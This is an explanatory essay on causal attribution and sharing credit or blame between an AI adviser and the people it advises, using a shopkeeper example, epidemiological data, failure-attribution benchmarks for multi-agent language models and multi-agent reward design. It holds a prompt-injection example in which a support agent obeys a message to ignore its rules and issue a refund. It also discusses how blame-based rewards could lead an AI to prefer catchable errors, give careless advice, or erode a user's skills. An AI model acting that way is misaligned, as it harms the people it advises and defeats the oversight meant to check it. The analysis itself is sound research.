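So far we have used only two facts about the shopkeeper, that she got the advice and that her shop survived. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating causes of effects by posterior effects of causes*, define a measure that can use everything we observed, including events after the advice. This measure, the posterior total causal effect, is the average difference a cause makes among cases that match the evidence. If the evidence includes the cause and the outcome, it is the probability of necessity for cases like hers. If we have no evidence about the case, it is the ordinary average effect. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Prospective and retrospective causal inferences based on the potential outcome framework*, therefore treat prospective and retrospective questions within one framework.

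In *Sharp bounds for posterior causal attribution given complete factual records*, Zhou and Sun (2026) calculate the limits when every variable in the model has a recorded value. Their three-step example fits the shop well. Suppose 60% of advised owners and 30% of the others go online. Of the shops that go online, 80% survive, compared with 20% of those that don't. The record shows that our owner got the advice, went online and survived.

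We can now work out what might have happened without the advice:

- The chance that she would have gone online anyway is at most 0.3/0.6, or 50%.
- If she hadn't gone online, the chance that her shop would have survived anyway is at most 0.2/0.8, or 25%.
- So her shop's chance of surviving without the advice is at most 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%.

The probability of necessity is therefore between 37.5% and 100%. If we hadn't known that she went online, the lower limit would have been 32%. If we instead knew that she had ignored the advice and survived offline, the lower limit would be 0.

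These calculations need the hidden influences on different steps to be independent, as the sepsis simulation did. If ambition makes owners both more likely to go online and better at running a website, the limits can be wrong. Zhou and Sun also show that an incomplete record can create a dependence between steps that would not exist in a complete one, so one missing step can make the calculation invalid.

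In their example, assuming that no step ever works in the wrong direction fixes the answer at 37.5%. In a larger example with two intermediate variables, each with three possible levels, the same kind of assumption only narrows the range. Without it, the probability of necessity lies between 20% and 100%. Ruling out wrong-way effects on the outcome lowers the upper bound to 80%, ruling them out for the intermediate variables lowers it to 57%, and doing both lowers it to about 45%. The lower bound stays at 20%. People who report a single figure have usually arrived at it by assuming that no step works in the wrong direction.

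A shop's other results, such as online orders and new customers, might also help show why it survived. *Retrospective causal inference with multiple effect variables* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extends posterior effects to use several outcomes at once, to identify causes more accurately. If the shop survived but its website attracted no customers, it would be harder to argue that going online saved it.

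### The adviser always comes second

When advice works only through the owner's decision, it can't have a higher probability of necessity than the decision. *Probability of Root Cause* proves this for posterior effects in general, if there is no confounding and the steps are independent. In the three-step example, if we assume no harm, the decision has a 75% probability of necessity. The advice also had to change the decision, which had a 50% chance of happening, so the advice's probability of necessity is 37.5%.

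This puts advisers at a disadvantage, because they can never score higher than whoever acts closest to the outcome. The paper's alternative is to look for the root cause, which must affect the outcome without merely passing on the effect of something further upstream. In our example, there is a 37.5% chance that the advice changed both the decision and the outcome, which would make it the root cause. There is also a 37.5% chance that the owner would have gone online anyway and that this saved the shop, which would make her decision the root cause. The remaining 25% is the chance that the shop would have survived whether or not she went online.

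These figures add up to 100%, but the rule shifts the disadvantage to the owner, who gets nothing for acting on the advice whenever the advice made the difference. The rule makes sense for a doctor or engineer who wants to stop a problem from coming back, since treating a later step may bring only temporary relief. It is less suitable for dividing credit between two parties who both contributed.

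### When the fractions add up to more than 100%

Epidemiologists have long faced this problem with diseases. An attributable fraction is the proportion of cases that would not have occurred if nobody had been exposed to a particular risk. Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome*, use Norwegian data on lung cancer in men:

| | No asbestos | Asbestos |
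| --- | --- | --- |
| Non-smokers | 0.12% | 0.67% |
| Smokers | 0.95% | 4.51% |

If the differences in the table are entirely causal, not smoking would have cut the risk for men with both exposures from 4.51% to 0.67%, preventing 85% of their cancers. Avoiding asbestos instead would have cut it to 0.95%, preventing 79%. The two fractions add up to 164% because at least two-thirds of the cancers needed both exposures. Preventing either exposure would have prevented those cancers, so they count towards both fractions.

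Removing one risk at a time makes the fractions add up, but each risk's fraction depends on the order of removal, as it did with the shop's causes. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* describes a study of chronic cough in which removing smoking would prevent 41.2% of cases, and removing both smoking and workplace dust would prevent 51.2%. If we remove smoking first, we credit dust with only the remaining 10%. In 1995 Eide and Gefeller proposed averaging over all possible orders. The resulting average attributable fractions are Shapley values, which add up to the whole preventable part of the disease.

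For the men with both exposures, smoking adds 0.83 percentage points to the risk if it is counted first and 3.84 if it is counted second. The average is about 2.34 points, or 51.8% of the 4.51% risk. Asbestos accounts for 45.6%, and the remaining 2.7% would have occurred with neither exposure. Luo, Deng and colleagues reach these figures by giving an exposure all the responsibility if it alone mattered, and dividing the responsibility equally if both exposures were necessary or either would have been enough, rather than by averaging over orders.

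These shares are exact even though we can't tell from the data how many men fall into each category. Suppose we replace one cancer that only smoking could cause and one that only asbestos could cause with one that needed both exposures and one that either could have caused. All four rates in the table stay the same. The shares do too, because each exposure gets 100% of one cancer and 0% of the other before the swap, and 50% of each after it.

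The exact answer depends on the assumption that neither exposure ever protects anyone, and on the rule used. Under one alternative rule that Luo, Deng and colleagues consider, the background risk gets 37% instead of 2.7%. Another rule treats exposing workers to asbestos as more blameworthy than smoking, and gives asbestos 56–57% instead of 45.6%, with the exact figure depending on how many men are in each category. Either tobacco or asbestos can therefore get the larger share from the same medical data.

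In their paper on interactive causes, Luo, Li and colleagues try to estimate how many men are in each category from a second outcome, such as body weight. They have to make assumptions about how body weight is distributed in each category, and for the lung cancer data they had to generate the weights artificially. Shops would at least have a second outcome, such as online sales, but the assumptions would be no easier to check.

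### What a Shapley share would need

The probability of necessity compares what happened with one alternative, but a Shapley share requires the outcome for every combination of causes. Our four causes have 16 combinations, and twenty causes would have 1,048,576. With 100 shops for each combination, we would need 1,600 shops for four causes and more than 100 million for twenty, and each survival rate would still have a typical error of 4–5 percentage points.

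Sampling can reduce this computation. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) applies average attributable fractions to ten risk factors for stroke, using data from 32 countries. Ten factors have over 3.6 million possible orders, but the researchers had earlier suggested that averaging about 1,000 random orders is reasonably accurate. The paper also accounts for the effects of risk factors on each other. For example, a better diet lowers blood pressure, so a later blood pressure treatment prevents fewer strokes.

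Sampling reduces computation but doesn't supply missing evidence. Ferguson and colleagues use a causal model to estimate what would happen under combinations they can't test, and they must assume the model includes every common cause of the risk factors and the disease. For the shop, an experiment could avoid some of these assumptions. We could draw a random order of the causes for each shop, put in place only those that come before the AI's advice, then give or withhold the advice at random. The average difference in survival between shops with and without the advice would be its Shapley value across all the shops, and we wouldn't need a separate group for every combination. But researchers can't randomly make owners unwilling to act, even though they can offer or withhold loans.

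Even that experiment would give only an average. To get an expected share for one shop that had all four causes and survived, we could divide the average by the survival rate with all four in place, as we did with the lung cancer rates. That works if none of the causes ever harms a shop. If any of them can, knowing all 16 survival rates exactly may still not be enough. A single shop could respond to the 16 combinations of causes in 65,536 ways, and we see its response to only one combination. We may be able to restart the AI from a saved state and change its advice, but we can't do the same with the shopkeeper, her friend or the bank.

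## What do tests on AI agents show when events can be re-run?

A developer can come close to re-running past events with an AI agent, though nobody can re-run the day the shopkeeper asked for advice. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in steps, such as searching the web, running code or sending messages. If the developer saves the agent's input at every step, they can restart it from any step with one thing changed. Researchers can also plant a fault and check whether an attribution rule identifies it.

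In most of these tests, several agents work on a task together, the result is wrong, and somebody wants to know which step to fix.

### Finding the mistake by reading the log

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the standard benchmark, Who&When, which contains 184 logs of failed tasks from 127 multi-agent systems. For each failure, three experts labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. This is a but-for test, but the experts applied it by judgement, without re-running the tasks. They spent about 84 hours on the labels and were unsure about 15–30% of their first attempts.

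Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to find the same agents and steps. At best, the models named the right agent in 53.5% of cases, when shown the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2%, when shown the log one step at a time.

Methods have improved since. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, trace how wrong information passed from step to step and select up to four possible causes of the failure. All the model results below use GPT-4o without access to the task's correct answer. The short logs average about 9 steps and the long ones about 52.

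| Method | Agent, short logs | Step, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, long logs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random guess | 29% | 19% | 12% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, whole log | 51% | 14% | 53% | 4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, step by step | 26% | 15% | 33% | 9% |
| Liao and colleagues | 67% | 50% | 74% | 33% |

The new method still picks the wrong step in half of the short logs and two-thirds of the long ones. It also doesn't re-run events. In its final stage, "counterfactual verification", a language model predicts whether fixing each suspected error would have saved the task. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems*, similarly estimate Shapley values and causal graphs from logs and simulate the alternatives. They report up to 36.2% accuracy in identifying the step.

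With newer models, a better method seems to add only a little accuracy. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) compared its method with ten others on Who&When and on a benchmark with much longer logs, using two current models. Its method found more of the decisive steps than any other in every comparison, but beat the best rival by only 2–3 percentage points. Its larger advantage was that it processed 66–90% less text than that rival.

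Planted mistakes are much easier to find than natural ones. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a method on labelled failures. The method found the right step in 90.9% of cases where researchers had planted the error, but in only 27.1% of natural failures from another benchmark. Part of the gap may come from length and training data, because the logs of natural failures have about 27 candidate steps each instead of 6, and there are only 218 of them instead of 6,257. Even so, a high score on planted errors is a poor guide to how a method will do on natural ones.

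### Replaying a run

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, describes a tool that re-runs the agent instead of judging its log. One example is a customer support agent that receives a message telling it to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. To find the step that caused the refund, the tool does the following:

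1. It restores the exact state before a step, including the agent's instructions, its available tools and all earlier messages.
2. It changes the step or redraws it. Changing it could mean forcing a different action, replacing what a tool returned, editing the earlier messages or switching to another model. Redrawing it means letting the same model choose again from the same state.
3. It lets the agent continue to the end, many times over, because the model's choices vary.
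4. It compares how often the bad outcome occurs with what happened in the original run.

Redrawing an early step has a side effect, because the agent then makes all its later choices again too. Suppose the agent decides to refund in 60% of attempts, and always carries out its decision:

| Step redrawn | Wrongful refunds afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| Look up the order | 60% |
| Decide to refund | 60% |
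| Issue the refund | 100% |
| Write the confirmation | 100% |

Redrawing the lookup seems to matter as much as redrawing the decision, but only because the agent then decides again. Shah therefore picks the latest step whose redrawing still makes a detectable difference. Here, that step is the decision to refund, which is the last point at which the run could have been rescued.

This works well for the refund, but it answers a different question from Who&When. If an agent makes a mistake at step 3 and misses a chance to correct it at step 8, Who&When's definition selects step 3 and Shah's rule selects step 8. For the shop, Shah's rule would select the loan, or some later event that could still have closed the shop, rather than the AI's advice. An adviser would rarely get credit under this rule, because people act on advice after receiving it.

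Redrawing a decision also compares the agent with its own usual behaviour. If the support agent always obeyed such messages, redrawing its decision would change nothing, and we would find no cause under the rule. We had the same problem when we measured an adviser's skill against its usual behaviour. Forcing a different action avoids this, but somebody has to choose the action, just as we had to choose a baseline for the AI's advice.

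### Two steps that fail together

Shah also tested the tool on small artificial models with known answers. One model has three steps, and its outcome is bad only if the first two both go wrong. To calculate Shapley values, the tool keeps some steps as they actually happened and redraws the rest. The coalition value of a group of steps is the probability of a bad outcome when only those steps are kept.

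The true total effect is 0.91, which implies that each of the first two steps goes wrong 30% of the time when redrawn. If we redraw both, the chance of a bad outcome is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, compared with 1 in the original run. We can work out the correct share for each step:

- If we keep it first, it raises the probability from 0.09 to 0.3, which adds 0.21.
- If we keep it second, it raises the probability from 0.3 to 1, which adds 0.7.
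- The average is 0.455.

The tool's estimates were 0.44 for the first step, 0.45 for the second and about 0 for the third, and they added up to 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time overcounts. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second, so the first step's effect should be 0.91, while the second's should be 0.7, for a total of 1.61. The rule about the last chance of rescue would identify only the second step, although both steps were necessary for the failure.

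The experiment shows that the tool can estimate Shapley values accurately in a simple case, but not that these values are the right way to divide responsibility, since the correct answer of 0.455 itself came from Shapley's rule.

### Degrees of responsibility among agents

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, use the modified Halpern–Pearl definition instead. Their system calculates each agent's degree of responsibility using the count that includes frozen variables as well as changed ones. They state that the degrees need not add up to one and are not shares of the outcome.

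Before calculating anything, Audita excludes commands whose effects never reached the outcome. In one simulated accident, two commands look identical in the message log, but a lock stopped one of them from taking effect. The blocked command is like the shopkeeper's unopened letter, and Audita excludes it correctly only because it also has evidence about what happened in the simulated world. After finding a possible cause, Audita removes it and re-runs the events to check that the risk of the bad outcome falls.

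Audita also has a duty layer, which checks whether each agent broke a rule assigned to it. An agent can then be a cause of a failure without being to blame for it.

Du and Chen tested the system on language models solving school maths problems. One agent plans, three solve the problem, one combines their answers and one checks the result. The researchers injected faults and compared each method's scores with the correct degrees of responsibility, taking duties into account:

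| Method | Error |
| --- | --- |
| Language model reading the log | 0.589 |
| Changing one step at a time | 0.408 |
| Shapley values | 0.223 |
| Audita | 0.170 |
| Audita without the maths answers | 0.159 |
| Audita without the duty layer | 0.408 |

Du and Chen describe this as a roughly threefold cut in error compared with the language model. The improvement over Shapley values is much smaller, and without the duty layer, Audita is less accurate than Shapley values. With the smallest model tested, Shapley values were more accurate than the full system, with an error of 0.041 against 0.111. The test favours Audita because the answers it counts as correct are degrees of responsibility adjusted for duty, which is what Audita calculates.

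There is stronger evidence that naming one culprit often leaves out part of the cause. Of 145 failures in the maths test, 138 had a joint cause: one agent solved the problem wrongly, and the agent combining the answers failed at its own task. In another test, language models assessed 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault and blamed someone every time, although the prompt offered "none" as an answer.

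Verdicts about who is culpable depend heavily on what duties we assign. When Du and Chen changed the standard of duty but kept the causal facts the same, the verdicts changed in 69.8% of cases. Even if we replay an AI adviser's decision accurately, its blame would still depend on whether we expect it to check a payment provider's notices.

### What happens when a cause is missing from the model?

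*CausalLoss-Fin* (Sharma, 2026) studies simulated agents that handle payment problems. A loss can come from an agent's bad decision or from faults in the systems that send the agent information. The agents are ordinary programs without a language model, so a replay differs from the original run only in what the researcher changes.

In one case, a customer pays for a $24.99 order, but the message confirming the payment gets lost. The agent keeps checking, never sees the confirmation and passes the case on, which costs the merchant $28. There is also a second fault, a message arriving out of order elsewhere. Fixing either fault would have saved the whole $28, so their separate effects add up to $56. Shapley's rule assigns $14 to each of these two faults and nothing to the other five in the case.

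A method that can only change the agent's actions instead implies that the agent should have shipped the order at the start, and it attributes the full $28 to the decision not to ship. Shipping would have turned out better, but the agent had no evidence that the customer had paid.

Sharma tested seven methods on 545 cases with planted causes, including 365 in which the information systems were at fault. The method limited to the agent's actions had no variable for a lost message, so it couldn't find the true cause in any of those 365 cases, and it wrongly attributed $114,383.40 of losses to the agent. An attribution for the shop would make the same kind of error if it used only the AI's messages and the shop's results, because it could credit the AI with any effect of the friend or the bank.

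Fixing one fault at a time identified the cause in every case with a single fault and every case where two faults were both necessary. It failed in all 70 cases where either of two faults was enough on its own, because fixing one changed nothing. In 27.8% of a separate set of cases without planted causes, the effects of the individual faults didn't add up to the total effect.

Shapley values identified the right cause in every planted case, but needed an average of 280.1 replays per case. Searching for the smallest set of faults whose repair removes the loss also found the right cause every time, with an average of 2.3 replays. So a developer who only wants to fix the system doesn't need to calculate shares, though they are useful if, for example, two suppliers have to divide the bill.

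### Shares without re-running anything

Jiang and colleagues estimate Shapley shares from a single run. A language model reads the transcript and maps which ideas each agent introduced, passed on or combined into the final answer. They then work out which groups of agents would have been enough to support each part of the answer, and divide the credit for that part among the agents.

The new method's results were compared with shares calculated by running every group of agents on 50 medical questions. Three agents worked independently on each question so that the two calculations should agree. The rank correlation was 0.814, where 1 would mean that both methods always put the agents in the same order. Removing one agent at a time gave 0.575, and asking a language model for its overall judgement gave 0.479. The new method needed about 14 model calls per question instead of 96, a reduction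 of 85.7%.

One of its recurring errors was failing to notice that either of two agents alone would have been enough to cause the outcome. This is a serious weakness when judging advice, because the AI's share of the credit for the shop falls from 1/3 to 1/12 when we notice that the friend said the same thing.

The researchers also studied four kinds of more complicated work, such as summarising meetings and applying legal rules, with 50 cases of each. These tasks had no correct shares to compare with, so the researchers corrupted each agent's output and measured how much the final score dropped. The rank correlation between the drops and the agents' shares averaged 0.87 for medium and strong corruption, but 0.61 for weak corruption. Some agents contributed little to a good answer but could still ruin it when corrupted, so the damage an agent can do is a poor guide to how much credit it deserves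 for a good result.

### What carries over to advice?

We could replay the AI's side of the shopkeeper's conversation. Suppose she mentioned that her friend had suggested an online store, and the AI then recommended one. We could delete her remark, restart the conversation and see how often the AI still recommends one. If it almost never does, it was probably repeating the friend's suggestion. Redrawing its answer many times would also show how reliably it gives this advice, which we need to know to compare its skill with its usual behaviour.

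Even this may be only approximate. Shah explains that models running on a company's shared servers can give different answers to the same input, even on settings meant to remove randomness. The order of the arithmetic, and therefore the rounding, can depend on what else the server is processing. A model running alone on a local machine with a fixed random seed replayed exactly. Du and Chen get exact results only when they run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. The company may also have changed or withdrawn the model by the time anyone knows whether the shop has survived two years.

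Re-running the conversation doesn't re-run what happened in the shop, and Audita loses its advantage when events can't be re-run. Du and Chen applied a version of Audita to the Who&When logs, which nobody can re-run, and it identified the right agent in 40.8% of cases. The same language model on its own was right in 41–51% of cases, depending on how it read the logs.

Influence that the log doesn't record is another problem. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination out of the recorded messages in one test, Audita missed 0.157 of the responsibility. It never wrongly assigned responsibility to an agent, but it no longer identified every agent involved. For the shopkeeper, the unrecorded part could include her friend's advice, her meeting with the bank and most of what she thought about in between.

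The tests' limited scope is another reason for caution. Shah's artificial model of a joint failure has only three steps, and Sharma didn't test any language models. Du and Chen simulated their accidents, although they based the accident types on real reports. These studies also mostly concern outcomes soon after the decisions, so they provide little evidence about a shop that has to survive for two years.

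### Could simulated people stand in?

A language model could play the shopkeeper, using her accounts and messages as a guide. Researchers could then run the next two years a hundred times with the AI's advice and a hundred times without it. They would also have to simulate her friend, the bank and her customers.

This would show how the simulated owner responds, but not whether a real one would respond the same way. We could check by simulating a real trial. The Kenyan trial would be a hard test because a good simulation would have to reproduce its different effects on strong and weak businesses.

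Passing that test would support using the simulation to predict average effects, but it wouldn't settle who deserves credit in a single case. As we saw, advice that saves some shops and ruins others can produce the same trial results as advice that never harms. Two simulations could therefore match the same trial but give different probabilities that a surviving shop needed the advice.

To find out what would have happened to this shop without the advice, we need to change only the advice and keep the simulated owner's luck the same. Running the simulation many times doesn't do this, because her luck differs in each run. Sharma can hold luck fixed with simple programs. Shah notes that this is hard with language models, because the conversations diverge after the change and the later random choices no longer correspond.

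Simulated people would be more useful for testing attribution rules than for applying those rules to a real shop. For example, researchers could give a simulated shop owner a letter from her friend, leave the letter out of the log, and measure how much extra credit each rule gives the AI.

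## Would a share of credit make a good reward for an adviser?

Developers who can re-run an AI agent could use its Shapley share as a reward in training, and a customer could use it to set a fee. The agent would then learn to give the advice that earns the largest share, which isn't always the advice that works best.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove in their 2021 paper on blame that this problem affects a whole class of rules. They study agents who share a goal and make a sequence of decisions. The agents' performance is their expected return, the total reward they earn on average under their policies, with later rewards counting slightly less. The blame to divide is the gap between this return and the best return they could have achieved together. A group's coalition value is how much of the gap it could have closed by changing its own policies while everyone else kept theirs.

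No rule for dividing the gap can guarantee all four of efficiency, symmetry, invariance (no blame for an agent who couldn't improve any group's result) and performance monotonicity (no extra blame for switching to a policy that does as well or better). The Shapley value has the first three, so it lacks performance monotonicity.

### Errors that somebody could have caught

A simpler case than the one in the paper's proof shows the conflict. Suppose the AI recommends a supplier and the owner always accepts without checking. The result is 1 if the shop survives and 0 if it closes.

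| Advice | Result if she doesn't check | Result if she checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a: a fraudulent supplier with perfectly forged records | 0 | 0 |
| b: a fraudulent supplier that a public register lists as dissolved | 0 | 1 |
| c: an honest supplier | 1 | 1 |

If the AI gives advice a, checking would not have helped the owner. Under invariance she gets no blame, so under efficiency the AI gets all of it, which is 1. If the AI gives advice b, either of them could have saved the shop, the AI by recommending the honest supplier and the owner by checking. Under symmetry and efficiency they then get 1/2 each. But the owner never checks, so a and b both produce 0, and performance monotonicity requires the AI to get the same blame for both, so the four requirements cannot all be met.

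A rule that meets the first three can even favour worse advice. Suppose the supplier in b also leaves the shop with debts, so that the unchecked result is −0.1. The gap is now 1.1, and the AI's half is 0.55, which is less than its blame of 1 for advice a, even though a did less damage.

An AI trained to minimise this blame would prefer errors that the owner could have caught, even though she never catches any. This preference would make sense if she sometimes checked. If she checked one recommendation in ten, advice b (without the debts) would save the shop 10% of the time and advice a never would. But then b would have the better expected result, so a rule based only on results would favour it too.

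In the paper's proof, two agents choose between three actions and earn nothing if both choose action 0. The best reward is 2, and either agent could reach it alone by switching to action 2, so each gets a blame of 1. If one agent switches to action 1, the reward rises to 0.9, but the other agent can no longer improve it. The agent that switched now gets all the blame for the remaining gap, so improving the result raised its blame from 1 to 1.1.

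### Which requirement should we give up?

Dividing the gap equally among all the agents would keep efficiency, symmetry and performance monotonicity. Each agent's blame would then fall whenever the result improved. But the owner would get half the blame for records that nobody could have recognised as forgeries.

Another option is to give up efficiency. Under the rule that Triantafyllou and colleagues call marginal contribution, an agent's blame is the best result it could have achieved, given what the others did, minus the actual result. The agent can't affect the best result, so its blame falls by exactly as much as the actual result improves, which is what we want from a reward.

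The table gives the AI's blame under each rule:

| Rule | Advice a | Advice b | Advice b with debts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shapley value | 1 | 1/2 | 0.55 |
| Equal division | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.55 |
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 1 | 1.1 |
| Average participation | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0.55 |

Marginal contribution no longer favours the catchable error, but the blame it assigns can add up to more than the loss. For advice b, the adviser and the owner each get a blame of 1, which makes a total of 2 for a loss of 1.

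Average participation is the paper's own proposal. For every group an agent belongs to, it divides the improvement the group could have made equally among the members, leaving out those who couldn't improve any group's result. It then averages the agent's part over all possible groups. The total never exceeds the gap but is often smaller, and for advice a, a third of the blame is assigned to nobody.

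This rule meets only a weaker version of performance monotonicity, which applies when a change of policy doesn't alter who could have made a difference. Switching from a to b alters that, because the owner could have caught b. Average participation therefore still favours the catchable error, though by less than the Shapley value does.

We also need to limit which alternatives count when we measure marginal contribution. Triantafyllou and colleagues describe a collision between a driver who ignored a stop sign but couldn't have avoided the crash, and another who would probably have avoided it by breaking the speed limit. If we judge only by results, we blame the driver who kept to the speed limit. We would also blame an AI for not recommending tax fraud if fraud would have saved the shop. We can prevent this by comparing the advice only with alternatives that the AI was allowed to give.

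### Tests with two agents and four

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the rules in two small simulations. In the first, two agents control one figure on a grid of 64 squares, some of which carry heavy penalties. One agent moves the figure but sometimes misjudges the squares' penalties. The other can override any move for a small penalty, and plans its interventions using a model of how often its partner chooses well.

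The overriding agent performs best when its model of its partner is correct. Marginal contribution and average participation also assigned it the least blame when its model was correct. Under the Shapley value and the Banzhaf index, however, the agent could have lowered its blame by misjudging its partner. A human who supervises an AI is in a similar position, so a Shapley-based penalty could discourage her from learning how reliable the AI is.

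In the second simulation, four agents choose between two levels of a graph. Their weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the team earns a reward at each step only if the combined weight of the agents on the lower level reaches a threshold. All four always choose the upper level, so they always fail. The researchers raised the threshold so that success needed at least one, two, three or four agents to switch. We can use the weights and thresholds to work out how much of the gap each rule assigns:

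| Agents needed | Shapley value | Marginal contribution | Banzhaf index | Average participation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 400% | 50% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 0% | 125% | 33% |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 75% | 13% |
| 4 | 100% | 0% | 50% | 7% |

Marginal contribution assigns blame totaling four times the gap when any one agent could have fixed the problem, and none when success needs two agents. A stricter rule assigns as much blame as possible without giving any group more than it could have prevented. It never overcounts, but in the researchers' test it also assigned no blame when success needed two agents.

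### Good advice that nobody follows

The zeros in that table show a weakness in performance monotonicity itself. Suppose the AI gives bad advice and the owner ignores it, in a case where good advice would have saved the shop if she had followed it. Neither of them could have saved the shop alone, so both get zero blame under marginal contribution. If the AI gives good advice and she ignores that too, the result is the same and the AI's blame is still 0, so it has no reason to give good advice to someone who won't listen.

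The Shapley value does distinguish the two cases. It gives the AI a blame of 1/2 for bad advice that the owner ignored and 0 for good advice that she ignored, because when the advice was good, only she could have improved the result. Most people would agree with that difference in blame, but it violates performance monotonicity, since both kinds of advice led to the same result.

The requirement is easier to defend if we apply it to the AI's behaviour across many clients. Some owners will listen, so good advice has a better expected result than bad advice, and a reward based on marginal contribution will favour it. This fails only when the AI can tell in advance which owners will ignore its advice, because it could then give them careless advice without penalty.

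The same weakness can stop a team of agents from learning to cooperate. If a task needs two agents to change their behaviour together, neither sees any improvement from changing alone. The Shapley value can reward an agent for changing before the others do. When success needs all four agents in a team, each starts with a quarter of the blame, and an agent that changes alone reduces its own blame to 0. This is due to the same feature that makes the Shapley value favour catchable errors.

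### Blame when the record is incomplete

We can only apply these rules if we know how the agents behaved. Suppose the shop closed on a fraudulent supplier and the AI's message is missing, so we don't know whether it gave advice a or advice b. Depending on the advice, the Shapley value would give the AI 1 and the owner 0, or give each of them 1/2.

Triantafyllou and colleagues meet the Blackstone requirement by giving each agent the lowest blame the evidence allows. In this example, the AI gets 1/2 and the owner gets 0, so half the blame goes to nobody. They also consider a less cautious method, which picks the plausible behaviour with the best expected return and calculates everyone's blame from that. It never assigns more than the true gap in total, but it can still blame an individual too much. Because a and b had the same result, the method could pick b and give the owner 1/2 when the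 AI actually gave advice a.

In the simulations, using a best guess about the agents' behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. The cautious version of the Shapley value never gave an agent too much blame, but it assigned less in total as the evidence got worse. The cautious versions of marginal contribution and the stricter rule assigned no blame even when the uncertainty was fairly small. Average participation stayed closest to the blame it would have assigned with full information.

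Triantafyllou and colleagues warn that assigning too little blame can encourage bad behaviour. The danger is greater if an agent can affect the evidence. For example, an AI company that keeps the only record of its advice would benefit from losing that record. We could remove this incentive by giving the benefit of the doubt only to people who weren't responsible for keeping the record.

### Rewards that don't have to add up

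Researchers who train teams of agents have long used a reward that gives up efficiency. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) explains the basic version:

difference reward = team's result − team's result if this agent had taken a default action

Suppose the default action is to say nothing, and the result would then have been 0.3. The AI's difference reward is 0.7 for the honest supplier, −0.3 for either fraudulent one, and −0.4 for the one that also leaves debts. This ranking matches the ranking of the results. If the default result were 0.5 instead, every reward would fall by 0.2 and the ranking would stay the same.

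The choice of baseline therefore doesn't affect which advice earns the most, even though it greatly changed the AI's share of the credit. It can still affect how quickly an agent learns, and *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* says that choosing a default action can be a problem. One solution is to average over the actions the agent might have taken under its current policy. *On the Use and Misuse of Absorbing States in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a 2018 method that uses this average as a counterfactual baseline, with a learned estimate of the team's result. The agent's reward is then its advantage over its usual behaviour, and training still converges to a policy that no small change would improve.

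We saw that an adviser who always gives good advice gets no credit on this measure. That would be unfair if the adviser were paid by credit, but it is harmless in training, where a reward of 0 just means that the agent has nothing to change.

The estimate behind the baseline must be accurate for actions the agent didn't take. *A Self-Evolving Default Action for Cooperative Tasks with Continuous Action Space* (2026) notes that this requires the agent to have tried each action often enough in each situation. An adviser that writes free text hardly ever gives the same advice to the same kind of client twice.

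These rewards don't need to add up to the value of the result, because each agent uses its reward only to compare its own possible actions. If two agents were each necessary, both can receive the full value, and both will learn to do the same thing again. If we gave each of them half, they would still prefer the same actions, so we would gain nothing from efficiency, the requirement that shares sum to the total.

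The baseline must not depend on the advice. Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) prove in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* that subtracting such a baseline doesn't change the average direction of training. Training makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows it. The probabilities of all the actions must add up to 1, so they can't all fall together, and subtracting the same amount from every reward has no effect on average.

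A good baseline mainly reduces noise. If most shops survive whatever the AI tells them, a reward for survival mostly credits advice that made no difference. Comparing each result with what would have happened anyway removes that credit. Li and colleagues show that this makes training less noisy if the baseline used is closer to the ideal one than 0 is, but they don't claim it always is.

A developer who wants to reward good advice therefore doesn't need to know what would have happened to a particular shop. Zero is also a valid baseline, so the developer can use survival as the reward. Knowing the individual counterfactual, which even a perfect trial can't give us, would only reduce the noise. The developer would still need a lot of shops and have to wait two years for each result.

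*Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that reduces noise by using information that arrives after the action. If the street later flooded, for example, we could compare the shop with other flooded shops. This later information must reveal nothing about what the agent did. So we couldn't compare the shop only with others that went online, because going online was the AI's advice.

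An adviser that works with the same owner for years could also lower the baseline by weakening the owner's own skills. If it never explained its reasoning and she gradually forgot how to choose suppliers herself, she would do worse whenever it was silent, and its advice would look more valuable. A safer baseline would come from similar owners who had never used the AI.

### Does it work for language models?

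Li and colleagues tested a version of this reward on pairs of language models solving maths problems. The Thinker, much like an adviser, suggests reasoning, and the Solver gives the answer. The Thinker's raw reward is the pair's score minus the Solver's score when working alone. It gets nothing if the Solver would have been right anyway, and a negative reward if it misleads a Solver that would have been right alone.

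In the main experiment, all four base models scored 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points higher with the new reward than with a shared reward on the test closest to their training problems. Results on other tests were mixed. On one small test, where each question was worth 2.5 points, the new reward raised three models' scores by 10 to 15 points and lowered the fourth's by 12.5. With a different training algorithm, one model's score on the main test fell from 87.0% to 84.4%. The comparisons also somewhat favour the new reward because it uses extra computation to score the Solver alone.

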